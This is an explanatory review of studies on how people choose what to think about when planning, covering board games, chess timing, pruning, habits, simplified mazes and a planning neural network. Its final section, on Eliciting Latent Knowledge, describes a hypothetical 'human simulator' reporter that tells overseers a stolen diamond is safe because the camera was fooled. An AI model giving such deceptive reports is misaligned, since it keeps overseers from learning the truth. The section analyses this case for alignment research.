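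Suppose black has two candidate moves, which score 2.3 and 1.8. The model searches the first move further and finds three replies for white, which leave black with a position worth 0.3, 4.8 or 5.2. White would choose the reply that leaves black with 0.3, so the value of black's first move falls to 0.3. The other move, at 1.8, is now the best, so the model searches it in the next round. If the pruning threshold is 4 points, the model also discards white's other two replies, which are 4.5 and 4.9 points worse for white than the best one.

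This is best-first search, the order that people mostly followed when they clicked on the spider's web. The model needs both the fast pattern count and the slower search. The count determines which moves the model examines first, which keeps the number of lines from quickly becoming unmanageable. The search corrects that initial ranking when a reply refutes the move that looked best. In one position from the experiments, the move that looks best without search loses, while another leads to a draw through a forced sequence of ten moves.

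The researchers fitted the model's ten adjustable numbers separately to each of 40 people who played against each other. The model predicted 40.8% of the moves not used for fitting. It did worse when they removed the pattern count, the search or the overlooked patterns. Overlooking is needed mainly to explain why people sometimes fail to complete four in a row or block an opponent from doing so. In another test, 30 people who knew the game watched short sequences of moves and judged whether humans or the model had played them. They were right 55.4% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%.

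The model also predicted some of what happened before the move, which is stronger evidence for it than matching people's moves, something many kinds of model might do. The squares it visited in its search resembled the squares ten players looked at while thinking, with an average correlation of 0.54. The average correlation for thinking times was 0.35.

In this model, deciding where to search next takes almost no extra computation. The model only compares numbers already calculated when judging positions, and it never estimates how useful further search would be. This is consistent with the shallow-control claim. But the numbers come partly from earlier search, and the model stores every line it has examined, which a person cannot do.

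The model also searches much more than a person could. *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (Zhang, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fitted models average 636 rounds of search. Kuperwajs and colleagues report brain recordings in which people run through imagined steps at intervals of 40 to 200 milliseconds. Even at the fastest of these rates, 636 steps would take more than 25 seconds, and each round of the model scores many positions. The rounds are therefore unlikely to correspond one for one to human thoughts.

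The excess search arises partly because the model stops at random, so it often continues after its choice is settled. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that people stop more sensibly. To predict thinking times, they had to add a rule that ends the search when further search is unlikely to change the decision. This rule resembles one based on the value of computation, but fitting the model to people's moves alone could not determine how strict the rule should be.

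### How practice changes depth

Van Opheusden and colleagues define planning depth as the length of the line of play rated highest when the model stops searching. To estimate a person's depth, they ran the model fitted to that person ten times on each of 5,482 positions and averaged the results. Depth therefore summarizes the fitted parameters and depends mostly on how soon the model tends to stop.

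In the learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one move between the first and last sessions, and the share of patterns they overlooked fell by about five percentage points. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a player 100 points ahead of an opponent should win 64% of the time. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Their weighting of the patterns got slightly worse, which lowered their strength by about 7 points. People also played a little faster in later sessions, so taking longer does not explain their deeper planning.

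Depth also increased and oversights decreased among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Unlike the people in the laboratory, these users also improved their weights, perhaps because their weights were less accurate at the start.

Another 30 people played games with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth increased by about 0.6 moves from the shortest limit to the longest, as it should if the measure reflects how much people think. But the players did not play better with more time. According to the model, they overlooked more patterns when they had the most time, and this cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead.

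The estimated planning depth, between four and six moves for most people, is less certain than the change with practice. Other studies and players' own accounts give lower numbers, and the model's estimates also fall when it includes a sensible stopping rule. The researchers describe the later moves in a plan as much vaguer than the first few, because random noise adds up along each line.

A more basic difficulty is that knowledge can look like depth. Suppose a player has two lines of two pieces that cross at an empty square. A piece on that square makes two threes at once, and the opponent can block only one of them. A beginner finds this by imagining their own move, the block and the winning reply, which is three moves ahead. An expert may know the pattern and play the square at sight. If the model has no such pattern, it can predict the expert's move only by searching, so it would overestimate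 how far ahead the expert looked. The measure would then show more search even though practice had replaced search with recognition, which is amortisation.

To test this possibility, the researchers repeated the analysis with other versions of the model, including one with three-piece patterns. Stronger players planned more deeply in all 22 versions where depth could vary. This makes the explanation less likely, although the researchers concede that they cannot rule out patterns that none of the versions included.

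### Thinking time in online chess

In a timed game, a chess player must repeatedly decide whether to think longer about a position. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) studied this decision in 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. They excluded the first 14 moves of each game, counting both players' moves, because many people play their openings from memory.

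To estimate how much thinking could help in a position, they used Stockfish, a chess program. A search one move deep stands for choosing without thinking, and a search 15 moves deep, at which Stockfish plays better than grandmasters, stands for the truth. The benefit of thinking is

benefit = chance of winning after the deep search's move − chance of winning after the shallow search's move

with the deep search providing both chances. In one of their examples, the shallow search uses the queen to take a pawn. The deep search finds that this lets the opponent sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and it offers an exchange of queens instead. The benefit of thinking is large here. When both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

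In all 11 time formats studied, players spent longer on positions where thinking was more beneficial. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent an average of about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was modestly stronger among better players. Within a single player's game, the correlation between time and benefit was mostly about 0.1 to 0.2, so much of the variation in thinking time has other causes.

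This benefit is something a player could know only after thinking. The researchers therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which treats the value of each of five candidate moves as uncertain before the player thinks. It is high when two moves look about equally good and a closer look could change the value of either. Expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the benefit known in hindsight. Players spent longer on positions with high expected benefit even when the deep search merely confirmed the move that had looked best at first. (The calculation still uses the deep search to decide how uncertain each move is, so it is not fully based on what a player could know.)

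These results show that, on average, players stop thinking at sensible times. Russek and colleagues make no claim about how players do this. A player could sense at a glance that a position is critical and set aside time for it, as chess teachers advise. But a player who simply thinks until one move is clearly ahead could show the same pattern without judging the position in advance. If this player wants to take the pawn with the queen and then notices the rook sacrifice, they have to start again with another move, so they would take longer in just the positions where thinking is most useful.

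Move times also do not show whether people deliberate about what to think next, because each one includes both the thoughts and any pauses before them.

The evidence on what players lose by using time is more informative about the process. The researchers measured this loss by how much a player's chance of winning falls as the clock runs down. The loss per second grows as a player uses more seconds, and it is larger when little time is left. An ideal player would therefore think longer when the benefit of thinking was larger, but by ever smaller amounts, and would speed up as the clock ran down. People's response times did level off in this way as the benefit grew, although the researchers note that this often happens in difficult choices for other reasons. People sped up less than the ideal player would, and they were slowest when they had an intermediate amount of time left. They also took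 different amounts of time in different formats even when the clock, the position's value and the benefit were the same.

An ideal player would not do this, because the format makes no difference once the player knows how much time remains. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn how long to think for each level of benefit in each format, and then reuse those times. If so, the decision to stop depends more on a stored response than on a fresh calculation, which fits the shallow-control claim. The researchers did not test this explanation against others.

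### Judging games that nobody has played

If knowing familiar patterns lets chess players think shallowly and still play well, people should struggle to do the same in a game they have never played. Zhang and colleagues invented 121 games in which players place pieces on a grid. In most of them the aim is to make a row of a certain length, but some have unusual boards, give one player an extra piece, or make the player who completes a row lose. Each of 484 people recruited online read the rules of ten of these games and of ordinary tic-tac-toe, and spent at least a minute on each. They could try out moves on an empty board. Some rated how likely a first-player win and a draw were, while others rated how much fun the game would be.

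The best model of the first group's judgements plays each game against itself with almost no look-ahead. It scores an empty square by

value = 2^(1 − d) + 2^a + 2^b

where d is the distance from the centre on a scale from 0 to 1, a is the length of the row the player would make there, and b is the length of the row the opponent would be prevented from making, with half a point taken off. There are adjustments for winning squares. In a game of four in a row, a square that wins adds 32 through a, while one that stops the opponent from winning adds 16 through b. Making three in a row adds 8, and stopping the opponent's three adds about 5.7. The model picks squares at random but strongly favours high scores. It plays 20 games this way, breaks each off after a random number of moves, counts unfinished games as draws and averages the results.

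This model accounted for 86% of the variation between games in people's average expectations. A version that moved at random and two models that searched thoroughly all did much worse. One of the thorough models was adapted from the four-in-a-row model and ran 636 rounds of search for every move. The thorough models often predicted a game's outcome with near certainty, while people's average judgements were more moderate and were wrong in ways that the simple model reproduced.

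So people can judge a new problem reasonably well by imagining a few plausible sequences of moves, and a quick look at the board could be enough to choose each move. They can do this without remembering thousands of positions, though they need some idea of what progress looks like. Most people have played tic-tac-toe, so the experiment does not remove familiar patterns altogether, but it suggests that memories of similar games are not enough by themselves. The language model GPT-4, answering without any explicit simulation of play, came close to people's judgements on games very similar to tic-tac-toe but not on games with rectangular or infinite boards.

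The experiment shows only a limited amount about individual thoughts, partly because the model predicts the average of about 20 people. If half of them worked out that the first player must win and the other half had no idea, the average would also be moderate, even though nobody had run a few shallow simulations. People also had plenty of time, 87 seconds on average, so they didn't have to choose each imagined move quickly. The trial boards give the model some support, because most people seemed to play against an imaginary opponent, often badly, and almost nobody started over more than five times.

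*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) extends the approach from judgements of a game to people's first moves and their predictions of how others would play. It explains these too with quick simulations that look only a short way ahead. First moves are a more direct test of shallow thinking, because each is one person's choice in one position.

### Better recognition or more search

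Psychologists still disagree about whether experts mainly recognise more or search more. Kuperwajs and colleagues list evidence for both. Some studies found that chess experts and novices search alike, while others found that experts search more deeply. In two experiments, researchers tried to disrupt search but not recognition by making people choose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards. Experts' play worsened more than novices' did, which suggests that search contributes much of their advantage. This assumes that counting backwards disrupts only search. If experts also used slow, deliberate control to decide which line to examine, counting would interfere with that too, and researchers could not separate the two effects.

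The four-in-a-row results suggest that better pattern recognition helps players search deeper. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed positions for ten seconds to 19 people who had completed the learning experiment and to 19 newcomers, then asked them to rebuild the positions. In one position, 84.2% of the experienced players correctly rebuilt a three-in-a-row, compared with 42.1% of the newcomers. Experienced players took longer overall, but they were more accurate with patterns that matter in the game even when both groups took the same time. The researchers propose that people who see these patterns more clearly can evaluate a position faster, which leaves them time to look further ahead.

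Making fewer oversights is also a form of better recognition, because the player notices what is there more reliably. A player who misses a threat will give the wrong value to every line that contains it, and may prune the winning move before examining it. Practice in this game therefore improved the choice of what to examine, even though the weights barely changed. The model cannot show whether experts also get better at control itself, because it has no separate process for choosing where to look.

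Chess may be different, since it has many patterns that people do not notice without long study. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect that chess experts also know more about which features matter. Kuperwajs and colleagues mention another proposal, that players progress from novice to expert through search, and from expert to grandmaster through recognition. This could explain why de Groot, who compared very strong players with one another, found little difference in how they searched.

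The dispute matters less for a predictor than for a psychologist. If one player sees the winning square at once and another finds it by looking three moves ahead, a predictor can forecast the same next move for both. The difference matters when the predictor must also forecast how long they will take, or what they will do when short of time. Imitating the process can also take a lot of computation. Fitting the four-in-a-row model to one person took about an hour on 20 processor cores, because the researchers could find out how well it matched the person's moves only by running the simulated search repeatedly.

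## Longer problems: pruning, depth limits and a network that learns when to plan

With practice, four-in-a-row players looked about one move further ahead. Many plans outside the laboratory have twenty steps or more, and simple arithmetic shows why selecting the right thoughts gets harder as plans get longer.

Suppose each step of a plan offers ten options, so there are a million six-step plans. A person who keeps only two options at each step has 2^6 = 64 plans to examine. But quick selection sometimes drops the right option. If it keeps the right option 95% of the time, the best plan survives all six selections with probability 0.95^6, or 74%. With twenty steps, the same person has about a million plans to examine and only a 36% chance that the best one is among them.

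| Options kept at each step | Chance that the right one is among them | Six steps: plans left | Six steps: best plan survives | Twenty steps: plans left | Twenty steps: best plan survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 1 million | 100% | 100 billion billion | 100% |
| Two | 95% | 64 | 74% | about 1 million | 36% |
| Three | 99% | 729 | 94% | about 3.5 billion | 82% |

Selection cuts the options at each step from ten to two or three, but the number of plans still grows exponentially with their length. Keeping more options makes it less likely that the best plan is dropped, but leaves far more plans to examine. The risk of dropping the best plan also accumulates from step to step, as errors can in the reasoning that language models write out. For the best twenty-step plan to survive 90% of the time, each selection would have to keep that plan's next step about 99.5% of the time.

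These figures assume that errors in different selections are independent. If a single blind spot causes all of a person's misses, the best plan may survive much more often than 36% of the time, although the person will then fail completely on some problems. Losing the best plan may matter little if the next best is almost as good. People also seldom settle all twenty steps before they start, and someone who acts on the first few steps and then thinks again can correct some earlier mistakes.

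### Dividing the problem

A traveller who knows some places that the best route passes through can plan each stage between them separately. If these places divide twenty steps into four stages of five, keeping two options per step leaves 2^5 = 32 plans for each stage, or 128 in total. The chance of keeping the best plan is still 36%, because the right option must still be kept at all twenty steps. But with so few plans to examine, the traveller can keep three options per step, which leaves 4 × 243 = 972 plans and raises the chance to 82%. Even keeping every option would leave only 400,000 plans, fewer than the million left by keeping two options per step when the problem is not divided.

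This works only if the traveller already knows good subgoals. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* points out that finding the best subgoals by checking every possibility takes more computation than solving the task. It suggests that people may instead learn which subgoals tend to help, or use a simpler cue, such as how many direct connections a place has. A person could judge this at a glance, so shallow pattern recognition could choose the subgoals too.

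People seem to look for such places without being told to. In an experiment in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, ten people planned deliveries in a town with a bottleneck. When asked to mark every place on the shortest route, in any order, they strongly tended to mark the bottleneck first. They may have thought of it first, but they could also have marked it first because it stood out on the map.

Subgoals also make a long plan easier to remember. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* describes simulated planners that tend to lose their place in long sequences. Jumping straight from one subgoal to the next shortened the sequence they had to track, which could determine whether they reached the goal.

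### Stopping at a large loss

Whether or not people divide a problem, they need a way to choose which options to drop. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people stop following a line of thought as soon as it runs into a large loss. This kind of pruning takes little effort because people don't consider what comes after the loss, but that also means they can discard a good plan.

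The 46 participants saw six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount of money. Ordinary moves won or lost 20 pence and a large win brought 140. The large loss was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for the rest. Participants first practised until they could reliably find their way between the boxes. Each round of the main task started from a random box and lasted two to eight moves. Eight moves allow 256 different sequences. Half the time, participants had to enter their last two to four moves all at once, so they could not see the result of one before choosing the next.

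From one of the boxes, a person with three moves can take a safe route that loses 20 pence, wins 20 and loses 20, for a total of −20. Another route starts with the large loss, then loses 20 more and wins 140. If the large loss is 140 pence, this route also totals −20, so a person who stops thinking at the loss and takes the safe route gives up nothing. If the large loss is 100 pence, the route totals +20 and that person gives up 40 pence. If it is 70 pence, the route totals +50 and the person gives up 70 pence.

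To estimate how often people stopped, the researchers fitted a model that weights each later gain or loss by the chance that the person is still thinking when they reach it. With a large loss of 70 pence, the risky route appears to be worth

value = −70 + (1 − s) × (−20) + (1 − s) × (1 − g) × 140

where s is the chance of stopping after a large loss and g is the chance of stopping after any other move. If both are 0.1, the risky route appears to be worth about 25 pence and the safe route about −18, so the person takes the risky one. If s is 0.6 instead, the risky route appears to be worth about −28, and the person takes the safe one. (These values of s and g are only illustrations.)

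A model in which people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices. The best model, which included chances of stopping partway through a sequence and a learned attraction to boxes that had often led to gains, predicted 91%. Huys and colleagues estimated that people were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. This was true of 14 of the 15 people whose large loss was 70 pence, 12 of the 16 for whom it was 100 pence, and 14 of the 15 for whom it was 140 pence.

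The researchers did not find that people pruned less when the large loss was 70 pence, although people would have done so if they had pruned only where it did no harm. When the best sequence included a large loss, avoiding it cost people the most money in the 70-pence group and the least in the 140-pence group. The researchers therefore call this pruning Pavlovian, meaning that the loss triggers it as a reflex, whatever the eventual result.

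A dislike of losing money can't by itself explain all of the avoidance. People did treat a large loss as about 1.4 times as bad as an equal gain was good. But for someone who considers the whole sequence −20, −100, +140 to value it as little as someone who ignores the final gain, the loss of 100 would have to feel like a loss of 240. The evidence for pruning also remained when the researchers let the model weigh gains and losses differently for each person.

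The learned attraction caused another mistake. One box was next to the large win, but moving to it cost 20 pence. With at least two moves left, people correctly made this move more than 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer reach the win and would have done better to move to another box and gain 20 pence. They still moved to the box next to the win about 40% of the time. The box had usually been a good place to go, and people did not fully account for having only one move left.

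We would expect both mistakes if people plan using quick responses, without working out the consequences. But the evidence for a fixed reflex has limits. With only about 15 people in each group, the comparison could miss a modest adjustment to the cost of pruning. When the large loss was 70 pence and only three moves remained, people could take it to reach the large win, but they often failed to when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. The researchers show that fixed chances of stopping can produce more avoidance deeper in a plan, although this depends on the order of gains and losses.

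People also differed in how strongly they pruned. Those with more signs of low mood, all within the healthy range, were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss. Knowing how a person reacts to losses, as well as how far ahead they look, would therefore help predict their choices in a task like this.

*Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (2015), a later study by Huys, Lally and colleagues, used a similar task and connects pruning with subgoals. In *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time*, Daniel (2015) describes three strategies that people in the study combined without instruction: they pruned, broke sequences of three to five moves into shorter pieces, and reused solutions. The study reports that people still pruned at large losses within the pieces, even when this was harmful. They also came to favour particular sequences of moves, which differed from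 person to person. Dividing a problem therefore does not remove the risk of missing the best plan within one of its parts.

Pruning alone is unlikely to explain how people handle very long plans. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, a review of a theory of how brains perceive and act, discusses a version in which the planner drops any plan that becomes much worse than the best one so far. The review concludes that this leaves far fewer plans to consider, but still too many when the plans are very long.

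### Planning a few steps, then relying on habit

Another way to handle a long problem is to limit how many steps ahead to search and use a stored estimate for everything beyond that depth. With ten options per step, looking three steps ahead means examining 1,000 sequences, whether the problem has six steps or twenty. Unlike pruning, which reduces the number of branches at each step, a depth limit keeps the number of sequences from growing with the length of the problem. However, the quality of the plan is limited by the accuracy of the stored estimate.

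Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, looked for this combination in people. They call it "plan-until-habit". Leaving aside any discount for rewards that come later, the value of an action is

value = rewards expected in the first k steps + stored value of the best action after that

where k is the number of steps the person thinks through. The stored value comes from rewards the person has received after similar choices. If k is zero, the person acts purely from habit. If k covers the whole problem, the person plans everything and needs no stored value.

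In their task, a person chose between two pictures, which led to another pair of pictures, and that choice led to one of four final pictures. Only one of the four contained a reward, and it stayed there for about five rounds before moving to another. Each choice led to its usual result 70% of the time and to a rarer result 30% of the time. These rare results made it possible to tell the ways of thinking apart, because they lead to different first choices in the round after a reward:

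| How the person reached the reward | Full planning | One step of planning, then habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual result, then usual result | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual result, then rare result | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare result, then usual result | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare result, then rare result | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Someone who plans every step aims for the final picture that held the reward. Someone who plans one step and then relies on habit aims for the middle pair of pictures that came before the reward, without considering how they got from there to the end. Someone who acts purely from habit repeats the choice that led to the reward.

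Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. At the first choice, both groups mixed full planning with one step of planning followed by habit, and the group with less time relied more on the second method. The best-fitting models did not need pure habit at this choice. At the second choice, where only one step remained, habit had an estimated weight of 0.59 in the group with less time and 0.37 in the group with more. People who relied more on habit at one choice tended to rely more on it at the other.

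Keramati and colleagues note that people who stopped planning after one step could not have behaved this way. The first step never brings a reward, so without a stored value both first choices would look equally worthless. In the six-box task, by contrast, Huys and colleagues had found that the model did no better when stored values replaced the parts of a plan that people had pruned. The results may differ because a box's average value is a poor guide when the number of remaining moves keeps changing, while a pair of pictures that recently led to a reward is a good goal to plan towards.

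The experiment shows that time pressure makes planning shallower, but it doesn't show how people choose the depth. A person might quickly judge how much time they have and set a limit, or start planning and use whatever estimate they have when time runs out. The task was also only deep enough to distinguish one step of planning from two. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a more flexible model, which looks further along branches where more thought is likely to help and uses stored values for the rest.

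### Leaving out details

People can also make partial plans, which reach far ahead without specifying every step. Someone packing for a flight needs to know that they will take a taxi to the airport, but not yet how to get from security to the gate. This example comes from *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020), by Ho, Abel and colleagues. In their theory, a person decides how precisely to plan each future situation, knowing that they can plan it in more detail later.

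The theory measures how far each plan departs from choosing at random, in bits of information. In a maze with four possible directions, deciding firmly on one direction at a particular square takes 2 bits. Leaning towards that direction, with a probability of 70% and 10% for each of the others, takes about 0.64 bits. A plan's total is the sum over all squares, and the best partial plan balances a low total against a high expected reward. When the researchers computed such plans for a building with four rooms, the plans were most detailed near the person and at doorways on the way to the goal.

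They then measured how long 50 people took to make their first move after a maze appeared, using 50 mazes of 9 by 9 squares. People took longer on mazes where the best partial plan had a higher cost, but this cost accounted for only 12% of the variation in average times between mazes. The number of squares examined by A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path, accounted for 0.3%. So people do not seem to search the whole maze the way A* does before they move, though much of the variation in thinking time remains unexplained.

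A person can also simplify the problem itself before planning. If someone moving a coffee table ignores the couch behind them, every path through the couch looks open, and no amount of careful planning will reveal the mistake. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho, Abel and colleagues propose that people choose which parts of a problem to represent by weighing

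value of a representation = result of using its plan in the real problem − number of things it includes

A person should keep an obstacle in mind if doing so loses them one point but ignoring it would lead to a detour that loses them three. They should leave out an obstacle that would never affect their route.

To test this, the researchers gave 161 people twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported greater awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would represent. This was also true when the obstacles disappeared before people started to move, so people had to plan the whole route in advance.

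Some obstacles might be easier to notice because they are close to the route, so the researchers designed mazes in which an important obstacle was far from the best path. They later showed 78 people two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted which obstacles people remembered, and it improved the predictions more than any of ten alternatives, including search methods and simple visual cues. But memory is an indirect measure of thought, because a person may briefly consider an obstacle, dismiss it and then forget it.

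Finding the exact best simplification would defeat the purpose of simplifying, because it would be much harder than planning once with every obstacle included. Seven obstacles allow 2^7 = 128 representations, and a person would have to make a plan with each one and then test that plan in the full maze. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good simplifications, so a quick learned response is only one possibility.

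### A network that learns when to imagine

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a recurrent neural network in which a quick learned response does control planning. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one moment to the next. This one has to find its way through a maze, and at each moment it can either move or imagine a sequence of its own moves.

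The maze is a 4-by-4 grid with walls between some of the squares, and a player who leaves the grid on one side comes back in on the other. A round lasts 20 seconds. The player first explores until they find a hidden goal, then lands on a random square and has to return to the goal as often as possible before time runs out. Each move takes the network 0.4 seconds, so it can make at most 50 moves in a round.

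At every moment, the network assigns probabilities to five options: moving in one of four directions, or imagining a sequence of moves. If it imagines, it generates up to eight moves the way it would currently choose real ones, while a learned internal model predicts where each would lead. The sequence ends early if it reaches the predicted goal location. The network then receives the imagined moves as input, along with a signal for whether they reached that location. This input changes its internal state and therefore the probabilities of its next moves.

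Imagining a sequence takes 0.12 seconds, 0.3 times as long as a real move, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average. This comparison is a simple case of the value of computation, but the network never calculates it.

Jensen and colleagues trained the network by trial and error on eight million rounds, which would take about five years to play without a break. Training made choices more likely when they led to more reward than the network had predicted, and less likely when they led to less. The same rule applied to the choice to imagine. The network also learned to predict its next position and the location of the goal, but the training included no signal for when to imagine and no direct reward for useful imagined sequences. After training, the researchers fixed the strengths of the network's connections. The training covered only about 3% of the possible mazes,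 so most of the test mazes were new to the network.

The trained networks ran an imagined sequence about 30% of the time. They did so more often at the start of a journey and when the goal was far away, and sometimes ran several in a row. They were less likely to run another after a sequence that reached the goal than after one that failed. The trigger for running a sequence is thus a learned response to the network's internal state, which includes what was just imagined.

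Controlling when to imagine improved the networks' performance. The networks collected fewer rewards when the researchers prevented them from imagining, and also when they imagined equally often but at random times, so they had learned when imagining was useful and not just how often to do it. After imagining a sequence of moves, a network was more likely to make the first move if the sequence reached the goal and less likely if it failed. When the researchers removed this feedback but let the network run for just as long, most of the benefit of imagining disappeared.

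The researchers compared the networks with 94 people playing the same game. They estimated people's thinking time before each move by subtracting the time needed to see the maze and press a key from the response time. They had measured this delay in rounds where people only followed a marked route. For both people and networks, thinking time was longer when the goal was farther away, and longest before the first move of a journey. On average, it was about 50 milliseconds shorter for the networks.

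The match is much weaker for individual moves. The researchers placed the networks in the same situations as the people and recorded how likely the networks were to imagine. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.186 with how long people thought, compared with 0.272 for distance to the goal alone. After the researchers accounted for distance, the correlation between the networks and people fell to 0.07. The networks thus reproduce the overall pattern, but they add little to what distance alone predicts about how long a person thinks before a particular move.

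Still, the networks show that a quick learned response can be enough to control planning. Each choice between moving and imagining takes one update of a network with 100 units. The network does not first search through the consequences of imagining, so it avoids the regress of thinking about whether to think. The researchers trained it only to earn rewards, not to copy people, but it still came to think longer in situations where people do.

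The network is not evidence that people learn control in the same way. It needed millions of rounds, while people played well after reading the instructions and seeing a demonstration. Jensen and colleagues suggest that people may have a general planning method that they can apply to new tasks, although that method could itself rely on quick control. The network also has only one kind of thought, so it doesn't choose between checking a hotel price, comparing two routes and asking whether the whole plan is sensible.

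As training progressed, networks of every size imagined less and relied more on immediate responses, a change known as amortisation. Small networks often imagined more than large ones. How much a system imagines therefore depends on its size and experience, as well as on the problem.

Some evidence suggests that brains imagine routes in a similar way. When rats rest in a maze, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, sometimes become active in the order of a possible route, which is called replay. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed such recordings and found that, when a rat paused before returning to a known goal, successive replays became more likely to reach it. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that, in people, rapid replay of possible future paths before a choice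 was stronger when planning was more beneficial. Neither finding shows what triggers the replay.

Long problems are still hard when a person imagines one sequence at a time. Suppose each imagined move has a 70% chance of being right. A six-move sequence is then entirely right about 12% of the time, so a person would need about nine attempts on average. They would need more than 1,200 for a twenty-move sequence. The network does better than this because each attempt changes the tendencies that generate the next one, but its imagined sequences never exceed eight moves.

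### Problems that last for hours or days

None of these studies tested problems that take hours or days. The sequences of boxes had at most eight moves, the picture task had two real choices per round, and the networks and people in the 4-by-4 maze had 20 seconds. These limits make planning easier to measure, but they exclude much of what people do when they work on a difficult problem. For example, someone planning a long journey may write notes, forget why they rejected a route, ask a friend and start again the next morning.

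If a person has a new thought every two seconds, an hour contains 1,800 of them. Even if quick selection picks a suitable thought 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting through the hour without a bad selection is about 17%. People who solve hour-long problems must therefore be able to recover from bad selections. They might go back because they quickly feel that something is wrong, or they might have to stop and deliberately review what they have done. To find out which, researchers would have to record when people return to an option they had dropped, and what they were thinking about just before.

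## Predicting a judge's answers: the human simulator in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

A person who works on a problem for an hour may have 1,800 thoughts, and a program that predicts their answer might have to repeat many, few or none of them. One argument from online discussions of AI safety is that the program has to be about as good as the person at choosing what to think about. The argument builds on the shallow-control claim, adding that the program must also choose which steps to compute. If it chooses badly, most of its steps won't help it predict the answer, and it would need a huge amount of hardware to make up for the waste. Its steps need not resemble the person's. The argument is more convincing for a problem that takes a person two weeks than for one that takes a minute. One critic replied that models much simpler than a brain can already predict most of what a person does, at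 least roughly.

Neither side of that exchange worked out how much computation a forecast would take. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) compared the computation needed by two systems, one of which answers questions by predicting what a human judge would say.

### Two ways to give the same answers

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part takes the start of a camera recording and a list of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. They call this part the predictor, but "video model" is clearer here because it predicts images, not people. Another part, the reporter, reads the video model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on scenes they understand well enough to label confidently.

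Suppose a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and leaves with the real one. The video model has to represent the trick somewhere to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond. The direct translator, which is the reporter the designers want, finds this information, puts it into human terms, and answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what a person would believe after watching it, and answers that the diamond is safe. The two reporters give the same answers in scenes that people judge correctly, so the training data fits both equally well.

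To compare how much computation the two reporters do, Christiano and colleagues assume that the video model and the judge both reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, such as "a thief is in the room" and "the alarm is ringing", whose links show which depend on which. Inference means fixing the observed variables and working out the probabilities of the others. The direct translator takes the results of inference in the video model's network and translates them. The human simulator runs inference on the video in a copy of the judge's network.

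The judge in this picture works out every variable and then reads off the ones that matter for the question. People in the click and puzzle experiments were far more selective. Christiano and colleagues mention such selection only briefly, when they discuss reasoning systems "using heuristics to decide what deductions to perform next". They expect that this would not change how a translator reads the system's conclusions. The simplification is reasonable for their purpose, but their basic comparison leaves out the effort of choosing what to think about.

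### What each reporter has to compute

The human simulator at first seems to need more computation than the direct translator, because it must do inference in the judge's whole network to answer even one question, while the translator only has to look something up. Training that penalises computation would then favour the translator.

But the look-up may be long. Suppose the judge has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the video model has a variable for what is at each point in space. With 100 points in each of three directions, the translator may have to check a million variables to find the diamond. If the video model becomes ten times finer in each direction, the translator may have to check a billion. The simulator's work stays the same because the judge's network stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues consider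 a video model with 10^13 variables, where answering almost any question could take a great many small steps.

Christiano and colleagues also worked through an example in the Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In their version, the video model tracks every cell, while people see only the number of living cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving and stationary objects. The translator has to match every cell of an object's pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. They assume that people's observations get coarser as objects get bigger, so the simulator's work grows more slowly, and the simulator is faster once the objects are large enough.

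All this assumes that the simulator can complete its inference. A network with 40 yes-or-no variables has about 1.1 trillion combinations of values, and each additional variable doubles that number. Some methods are better than trying every combination, but none handles every case. For example, a person who sees an encrypted message can't feasibly infer the original text, and neither can a computer that reasons with that person's model of the world. Exact inference is just as infeasible in the video model's network.

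Both networks therefore give only approximate answers, which tend to improve with more computation. The translator has an advantage because the video model has already done a lot of inference about the scene. Suppose the video model takes a million steps to infer that a thief hung up a picture, and the translator needs 10,000 more to put this into human terms. If a simulator that starts from the video needs 500,000 steps to give equally good answers, the translator adds much less work, even though it reads a far larger network. If the scene is easy and the simulator needs only 1,000 steps, the simulator adds less work.

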